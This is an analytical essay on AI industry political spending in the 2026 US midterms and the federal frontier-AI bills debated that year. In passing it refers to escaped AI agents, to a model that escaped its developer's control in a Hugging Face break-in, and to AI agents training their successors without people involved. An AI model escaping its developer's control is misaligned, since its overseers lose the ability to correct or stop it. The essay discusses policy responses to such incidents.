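Leading the Future began in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in initial funding. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. It has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its stated mission, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain AI superiority, and to oppose those policies' supporters. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that it also aimed to quash the debate over whether AI could overpower humanity.

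The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million in 2025. Smaller donors included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, but they gave only half. In June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, citing a New York Times report). Some employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

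OpenAI wrote that same month that no outside political group represented its views. Brockman called his donation personal, and the company itself did not donate. But OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 to shield companies from state rules, and it welcomed New York's RAISE Act only after the governor had weakened it. Leading the Future took much the same positions, so OpenAI was mainly distancing itself from responsibility for the group's advertisements.

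### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First Action in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors and works with three super PACs. Public First PAC is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. According to the Texas Tribune, Public First Action's priorities are state authority over AI, protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement that developers of advanced models tell officials in advance what they are doing.

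Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026 and had given $40 million by August, on the condition that none of it go to candidate elections. A Public First spokesman told CNBC that the first gift was only for educating the public about AI policy. The group could easily have kept to that restriction, because it had spent only $20 million of the $80 million it said it had raised by the end of June.

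The condition still matters less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $40 million on elections. If a company then pays the $20 million for education, the group can spend all $60 million on elections and still meet the condition. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Outsiders cannot tell whose money that was, or whether the nonprofit could have given it without Anthropic's money. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million directly to Public First PAC, with no such restriction.

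Two Democratic organisers started a third group, the Guardrails Alliance, in June 2026. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Stan reports that some OpenAI staff jointly promised it over $200,000 in July, less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

### Pledged, raised and spent

Published totals for these groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. CNBC reports Leading the Future's claim that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while The Texas Tribune puts the total for that period at just over $50 million. Part of the gap is probably pledged money, which donors may never pay, as the Brockmans' missing $25 million shows. The table draws on CNBC, Axios' second-quarter report, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles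 up* (2026).

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the group's own account | More than $140m by April 2026 | $80m by the end of June 2026 |
| Spent on races by the end of June 2026 | More than $24m | $20m |
| Cash at the end of June 2026 | $31.5m, after passing $20m to its two arms | About $2.1m in the three super PACs; the nonprofit's balance is not public |

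Both networks also hide some of their funding sources from voters. Public First Action conceals most of its donors. Leading the Future has to disclose its donors, but Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this breaks the disclosure rules.

The totals for Congress do not include spending on state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Meta's super PACs were ready to spend $65 million on friendly state candidates, and that Meta and Google together created a $10 million fund for California's legislature.

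### New York's 12th District

The networks clashed most directly over a heavily Democratic Manhattan seat, where the primary would effectively decide the winner. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir employee who was a main author of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. Leading the Future made him its first target.

It spent about $8 million against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, though Jenkins attributes $13 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, added $3.3 million, and the new Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. By Sledge's count, the two AI networks alone spent $21.3 million on the contest, about two fifths of their total spending on primaries that year.

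An early advertisement against Bores was unusual in discussing AI policy. It argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". In Texas, American Mission promoted the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a means to "defeat China". The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups by August, and most did not discuss AI as an issue. Public First's advertisements also avoided the issue. Advertisers choose whatever message they think will sway voters, so people who saw these campaigns usually could not tell that they concerned AI regulation.

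Bores came a close second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told his supporters he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies, on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

If Leading the Future wanted a congressman who opposed AI regulation, it failed, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. According to CNBC, the network supported the RAISE Act as signed and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter original. It did not target Lasher. This choice of target makes most sense as a warning to other legislators not to lead campaigns for tougher rules. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, made a similar point to Rogelberg. He also thought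 Public First had failed, because it wanted to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, argues that the attack on Bores backfired. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. But Bores also had nearly $19 million of advertising supporting him, which would probably raise any candidate's polling, so Calvin's account doesn't show how much of the rise came from the backlash. In the same article, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto did not claim credit for the defeat.

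The result doesn't show that the attacks worked either. Lasher was the favourite, and he had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. No other contest was similar enough to show how Bores would have done without either network, so the effect of the $8 million can't be measured.

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, including primaries, according to White, whose tracker covers smaller groups as well as the two main networks. Of that, $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. The Democratic lead probably comes from the Manhattan primary fight over Bores. White's method counts money spent against one Democrat in a primary as money for the Democratic side, so that fight would account for about $27 million. Without it, the Republican total would be slightly higher than the Democratic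 one.

After June, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White's guide says 72% of tracked money went to competitive contests, which is compatible with Sledge's figure because it includes crypto money and close primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million. It finished with just over $20 million left.

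Sledge's sources think the networks had realised how much voters disliked AI. The industry may also have been saving money for the next Congress, or may have seen little point in angering Democrats who were likely to win. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using spending records alone, though AI's unpopularity best explains why so few advertisements mentioned it.

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive seat. According to Stan, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports nearly $4.1 million, including spending on Graham's primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

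Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It could cite Colorado's 8th District, where it had spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. He lost to Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the discrimination law that xAI and the Justice Department later challenged in court. But Public First had also spent $960,000 in a primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican who then lost in Alabama. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats won both chambers that night, so the candidates' party is the simplest explanation for these defeats.

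Leading the Future measured success differently, having said in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a friendly member from a safe seat is as useful as one from a marginal seat, and the network gained several.

### What a win rate can show

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's.

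A network that mostly supports incumbents and front-runners will have a record close to Leading the Future's whether or not it influences anyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 26 candidates each have a 95% chance of winning before any super PAC gets involved. On average, 24.7 of them will win even if the advertising does nothing. The network may still gain goodwill without changing any results, since members remember who helped them.

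A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but most of its wins came in races its candidates were expected to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, one more than coin tosses would produce on average. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto money, a serious setback for a strategy that relies on fear. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, adds that the industry's main bill had already stalled in the Senate in September.

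Ten wins out of 18 is too small a sample to prove that the money was useless. Even if advertising raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a researcher would need roughly 200 close races to detect the effect reliably from wins and losses. White found only 44 competitive contests with crypto or AI money, including primaries.

A better test would compare each candidate's share of the vote with polls or forecasts from before the network entered the race, and do the same for similar candidates it did not support. This could still mislead if the network tends to pick candidates who are already gaining support. To avoid that problem, a network could choose 40 similar areas, advertise in 20 of them selected at random, and compare the votes. It would learn how much its advertising changes the vote, but would have little reason to publish the result if the effect was small.

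### Whether candidates kept talking about AI

Leading the Future would gain more from frightening legislators into silence than from winning a few extra seats. Ian Vandewalker, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that after such spending, policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thought the super PACs were mainly electing people who already agreed with them.

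Several candidates were not afraid to support AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill after pressure from the White House, criticised AI super PAC money in his campaign, and won his June contest for the state senate. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed told voters that AI was the most important issue of the election. He wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). El-Sayed won his Senate race even though Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent, so supporters of a ban will have an ally in the Senate.

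The Guardrails Alliance, which supported El-Sayed, ran advertisements attacking members of both parties over their positions on AI. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, ran similar advertisements against Republicans in four states. By the autumn, several organisations thought AI regulation was a good issue on which to attack opponents, while the best-funded network avoided mentioning it.

This evidence is biased because candidates who decided to keep quiet do not make news. A fairer test would be to check, across a large group of legislators, whether those most vulnerable to a primary challenge sponsored fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores than those in no danger. Carson, of Public First Action, says he has seen more bills and discussion, but he attributes this partly to alarm about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The winners are also limited evidence, because voters consider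 many other issues more important than AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen faster in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

Sam Altman told Politico in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In the interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarises, he said that pouring money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI, and that he no longer gives to any candidate. He was probably right about public opinion, but an investor who wants to stop a particular bill in committee does not need the public to like AI. His conclusion was also convenient, since the political donations of his company's president had become an embarrassment to the company.

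### Is Anthropic's money industry money?

Critics object that Public First is simply another part of the AI industry. White describes Rutinel as the winner from the "Anthropic-backed, self-described 'AI safety' faction of AI money". She told NPR that the fight between the super PACs mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Kovacevich thinks there might have been no fight if Anthropic hadn't pushed for state laws. On this view, the two companies, both preparing to sell shares to the public, were fighting each other through the campaigns in Manhattan.

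The reply is that the two sides were asking for different things. Public First supports disclosure duties and state laws that already bind Anthropic, and wants Congress to leave them in place until it passes adequate federal safeguards. Its donors include employees of Google and OpenAI, who gain nothing commercially if Anthropic does well. Leading the Future promised to spend over $100 million, and candidates like Bores would have had far less help against the attacks if the safety movement had refused all company money.

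The reply answers the charge that the two networks are interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that Public First is independent. Anthropic already does much of what the laws would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a careless rival, and a law can benefit both the public and Anthropic. The networks' policies also differ less than their advertising budgets suggest. Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, which was Amodei's position in 2025. In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds for governor. Public First praised his apparent opposition to preemption, while Leading the Future, which wants preemption, pledged $5 million to help him.

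If Public First campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed, such as a licence that officials could refuse to grant, that would be better evidence of independence. Disclosing its donors' names would also help, because without them neither voters nor the candidates who accept its support can know how much of that support depends on one company.

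## The federal frontier bills of 2026 and the split among safety advocates

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal audits and reporting duties for frontier developers in exchange for barring states from regulating AI development for three years. Safety advocates had found it easy to oppose the 2025 moratorium, which gave them nothing in return. They were divided over the new proposal, which included much of what they had been asking for.

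### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists two more Democrats and two more Republicans who helped release it. Its core was a federal version of the state frontier laws, though it also covered schools, layoffs and cybersecurity. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. They and smaller frontier developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an incident could count even if it harmed nobody. The break-in at Hugging Face would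 therefore probably have qualified, though it would not have in Illinois.

The draft also offered a stronger regulator than any state could build. It would have moved CAISI out of the government's standards agency, given it $100 million a year and let it write binding rules. A licensed "independent verification organization" would have audited each large developer every six months. These auditors would have judged whether the company's precautions were adequate, a judgment Illinois does not require.

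Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the licences matter a great deal because developers choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors will therefore compete to cause developers the least trouble unless an agency can put the bad ones out of business. He sees a similar weakness in the state rules on safety frameworks. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and a federal agency could have set a minimum quality.

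He also found two gaps in the draft. It did not clearly require a company to improve precautions that an auditor judged inadequate. And it protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a dangerous training run may be legal.

In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate the sale and use of AI. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Bullock thought most safety advocates would have supported or tolerated a swap limited to those three laws. He doubted that a court would limit it that way, because courts usually consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down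 a California rule against selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the rule in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock was almost certain that the draft would override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

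### The campaign against the draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group led by Brad Carson of Public First, began advertising against Trahan in Massachusetts days before she published the draft. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state law into a federal ceiling. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions, which included the independent audits that ARI itself wants. The advertisements associated preemption with civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Bullock's reading of the preemption clause supports some of ARI's concern about laws that protect children.

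The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said the protections did not justify overriding the states. The union federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed preemption, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues refused to support the draft because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Two years earlier, Lieu had wanted to know exactly which danger an AI law would prevent.

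Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, wanted preemption but planned to get his AI bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee instead of Obernolte. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. So the draft was not about to become law, even without ARI's opposition.

### Take a deal or wait for a better one

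Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who liked the draft, thinks its opponents were betting that a later deal would be better, because states were still passing laws and voters were paying more attention to AI. He thinks they were also counting on the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. Child-safety groups, unions and populists would gain little from a bill that gave up state powers in return for protection against catastrophe, so a safety group that accepted the trade risked losing them as allies.

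Bullock gives another reason to wait. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 were meant as a foundation, and stronger ones could follow in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the dangers grew. Congress also legislates so rarely that a framework designed for the politics of 2026 might remain in force long after it became inadequate.

The case for a deal rests mainly on how long it takes to build a competent agency. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have enough staff, money and legal power to regulate it, and it cannot hire and train the staff it needs in a few months. Without a statute, officials will also keep improvising, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. For these reasons, Bullock favoured amending the draft, which he thought would do more harm than good as written. He thought a version with narrower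 preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent start.

Leicht accepts that the June draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who takes catastrophic risk seriously but disagrees with the coalition about copyright, privacy or jobs may avoid the subject after seeing the advertisements against Trahan. He says the movement's leading groups risk acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat", and wants donors to fund organisations with different allies and strategies. His worry is reasonable, though the advertisements evidently did not deter Trahan, who introduced a bill seven weeks later.

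Events since June mostly favour the people who waited. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed preemption in July, and by December none of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws. But escaped AI agents and a Democratic election victory probably did more to change the terms than the campaign against the draft, and nobody could have counted on either in June. Better terms also help only if they become law. The revised bill has lost its formal Republican co-leader, and any bill in the new Congress will still need 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president who wants preemption.

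### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents within 72 hours, even if it had no revenue. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, roughly five companies, would have to continuously engage a licensed verification organisation.

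The July bill also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft had no such power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with an expedited hearing at which the government had to prove its case. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Because the power covered internal use, it would have applied to a model that escaped during testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

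The new preemption clause covered only state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which was close to the one-for-one swap that Bullock had said most advocates would accept. He now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Leicht thought it worth trying to pass. A sponsor can be expected to select praise for a press release, and ARI does not appear in this one. But several of the people quoted had criticised the June draft, and they mentioned faults that remained in the bill.

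The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), for instance, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If Congress overrode Illinois's audit requirement on the day it passed the bill, and the new federal office took two years to license its first auditors, developers would face no mandatory audits in the meantime. The bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections and gave the new office no money. It did not specify whether preemption would survive if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, so states might have remained barred from filling the gap.

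The revision is good evidence that Bullock's approach of criticising a text in detail and then asking for changes works. ARI's campaign may also have helped by showing the sponsors how much trouble broad preemption would cause them. The effects of the two methods are hard to separate because the sponsors faced both at once.

### The Senate talks

Over the summer, senators began negotiating their own bill. The main participants were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account from aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision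 in court. The bill would also override state laws.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, Cruz's main opponent over the moratorium, made her concerns public on 9 September. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered the Senate bill the most likely route to a law that year. But the senators had not published a text by mid-September. In October, Cantwell released six principles of her own in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). By early December the talks had not produced one of the main bills.

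Safety groups asked for more in September than they had in June. On 16 September ARI (2026) and its allies sent Senate leaders a letter setting out minimum terms for a federal law: the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards, independent audits must be compulsory, and states must be free to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as proof that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Even the July FRONTIER Act, which Encode had welcomed, did not meet these terms.

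### Anthropic's draft bill

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026), it committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company and asked governments to require the same of every frontier developer. Sam Altman agreed within hours. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry".

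Like FRONTIER, the draft required outside evaluators to examine developers for catastrophic risks. An evaluator would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". For example, a company could legally reject an evaluator that asked for six weeks and full access to its records, and hire one that asked for two days and a questionnaire. The rule on fees would not prevent this, because the lenient evaluator would profit by being hired again.

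To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The judge was to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The July FRONTIER Act instead let the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, so Anthropic's version might not have caused a long delay. The bigger obstacle was having to prove a novel danger to a judge with no expertise in AI, using information largely from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

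The court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. In the Hugging Face break-in, a model did escape its developer's control, but nobody was hurt and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. To block that model, officials would have had to show that a much worse incident was imminent. FRONTIER's emergency power had a similar threshold, though, so Anthropic's draft was weaker on this point mainly because of the court procedure. State law uses the same numbers to define the risks a developer must plan for. A threshold that makes sense for planning may be too high for an emergency,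 when officials rarely know how many people will be hurt.

Like FRONTIER, the draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports but left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to obtain than under existing law. The Commerce Department could never define what counted as a safe model, so stricter rules would have needed another act of Congress.

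Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than FRONTIER on companies' security, on what to do when a model breaks out, and on AI that automates AI research. Those provisions address serious concerns for anyone who fears an AI takeover, but they do not make up for the draft's weak power to stop a model once something has gone wrong.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned a framework that Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language, and that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that asked what a bill might look like. He added that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that staff were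 still working out whether they could become law.

Cimino compared the court procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. The comparison is accurate, since American safety inspectors also have to ask a court to stop imminently dangerous work. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is limited while a loss of control over AI might be permanent, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue later. Anthropic has good reason to fear that power after its 2026 disputes with the government. But Cimino said the new procedure would not replace export controls, which officials had used against Fable 5. If so, the draft would have left those controls in place while making the more transparent alternative harder to use.

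Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The company was willing to discuss the court's burden of proof and would reconsider the threshold, which Cimino said came straight from California law. Mowshowitz thought these concessions did not address the main problem, which was that Anthropic had offered a weak bill as a starting point when stronger ones had become politically possible.

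The draft falls well short of Amodei's essay, even allowing for the few weeks between them. It is much closer to Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024, when the company opposed a specialist regulator and most penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic has consistently supported publication and outside evaluation and resisted a regulator with wide discretion over its models.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

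OpenAI's general statements favour regulation more than its record on specific legislation does. Altman quickly agreed with Amodei on embedded evaluators, and in early December he and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Neither amounts to support for a particular bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act will be a useful test, because it would create the kind of licensing that Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.

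The public record shows little about what Google and Meta want from these bills. Both signed the White House accord, but Google opposed a new AI agency in 2023 and Meta refused to sign the EU's code, which suggests that neither would ask for a federal regulator with binding powers.

The companies have been more open about model weights. In July, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open-weight models, Nvidia organised a letter opposing them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed several days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic is the only one of the three that has never released an open-weight model.

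### Three bills without broad preemption

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan had revised FRONTIER so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash marks a point it does not cover.

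| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government may block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary may block release or order an emergency halt |
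| Liability | — | — | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | CAISI may set them |
| Preemption of stronger state laws | None | None | None |
| Start date | — | — | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D); Obernolte still in talks | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |

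FRONTIER is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the first term in ARI's September letter. But its auditors could still reveal a great deal, and the government could stop a dangerous model.

Under MONITOR a developer must wait for permission to release a model, while under FRONTIER it may release one unless the government intervenes. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and welcomed the fact that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Licensing goes much further than independent monitoring. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Officials could still use that power as punishment, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

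The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own employees, used them. It is the only one of the three bills that addresses how fast AI improves. CAISI could make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the computing power and other resources used to build a model. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, and could refuse to let a developer use AI agents to design, train and test their successors with no people involved. In 2023, OpenAI had suggested an international cap on the yearly growth of AI capability, but no earlier bill in Congress had addressed the problem so directly.

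The sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. Maloy said it would leave Utah room for its own safeguards. Her support shows that a Republican can back strict federal rules that don't preempt state law, though one co-sponsor is far from a majority. The bill's delayed start is a more practical weakness. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, and developers might release several generations of models before then.

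Another objection is that SAFE would end the release of open-weight models at the frontier. As with SB 1047, a shutdown order could not reach copies that people had already downloaded, and tests before release would reveal little about a copy whose safeguards had been removed. If such a copy broke into a company's network on its own, the original developer might be liable for damage done by a model it no longer controlled. Few companies would take that risk by releasing their most capable system.

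The seriousness of the objection depends on the final wording. Legislators could hold the person who modified or ran the model responsible, or exempt models below a certain level of ability. They could not easily solve the problem for a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, though a supporter of the bill would answer that nobody should publish such a model. American law would also do little about powerful Chinese models that people can already download. Gold, whose open letter responded to Amodei's essay, wants the opposite rule, which would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow AI development, presumably because a developer would earn less from a model that its rivals could copy at once. The rule would also let criminals copy these models.

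### Safety staff and the advocates outside

The leaked draft also undermined an argument that many safety researchers give for working at frontier developers. As Hashim describes it, Anthropic has long said that leading in AI gets it into policy discussions in Washington, where it can argue for policies strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. In October 2026 it was part of those discussions, but its proposal was weaker than a bill that two members of Congress had already introduced.

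Eight days before the leak, Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, ran a piece headlined "Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'". Yoshua Bengio's call reflects a common suspicion among outside advocates that safety staff lend credibility to companies that will build the dangerous system anyway. The obvious reply is that their replacements might care less about safety. Staff are also the only people who see unreleased models every day. ARI's September letter relied partly on accounts from whistleblowers, who need current knowledge of what a company is doing.

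Advocates outside the companies may also come to depend on money from the companies' employees. Leicht finds that these future donors' views range from reserving the best models for the companies' own use to nationalising the companies, and many would not choose the tactics of ARI and its allies. An employee who follows Bengio's advice may give up influence inside a company and some of the wealth that could pay for advocacy outside it.

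On 9 October, the day after Bengio's appeal, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

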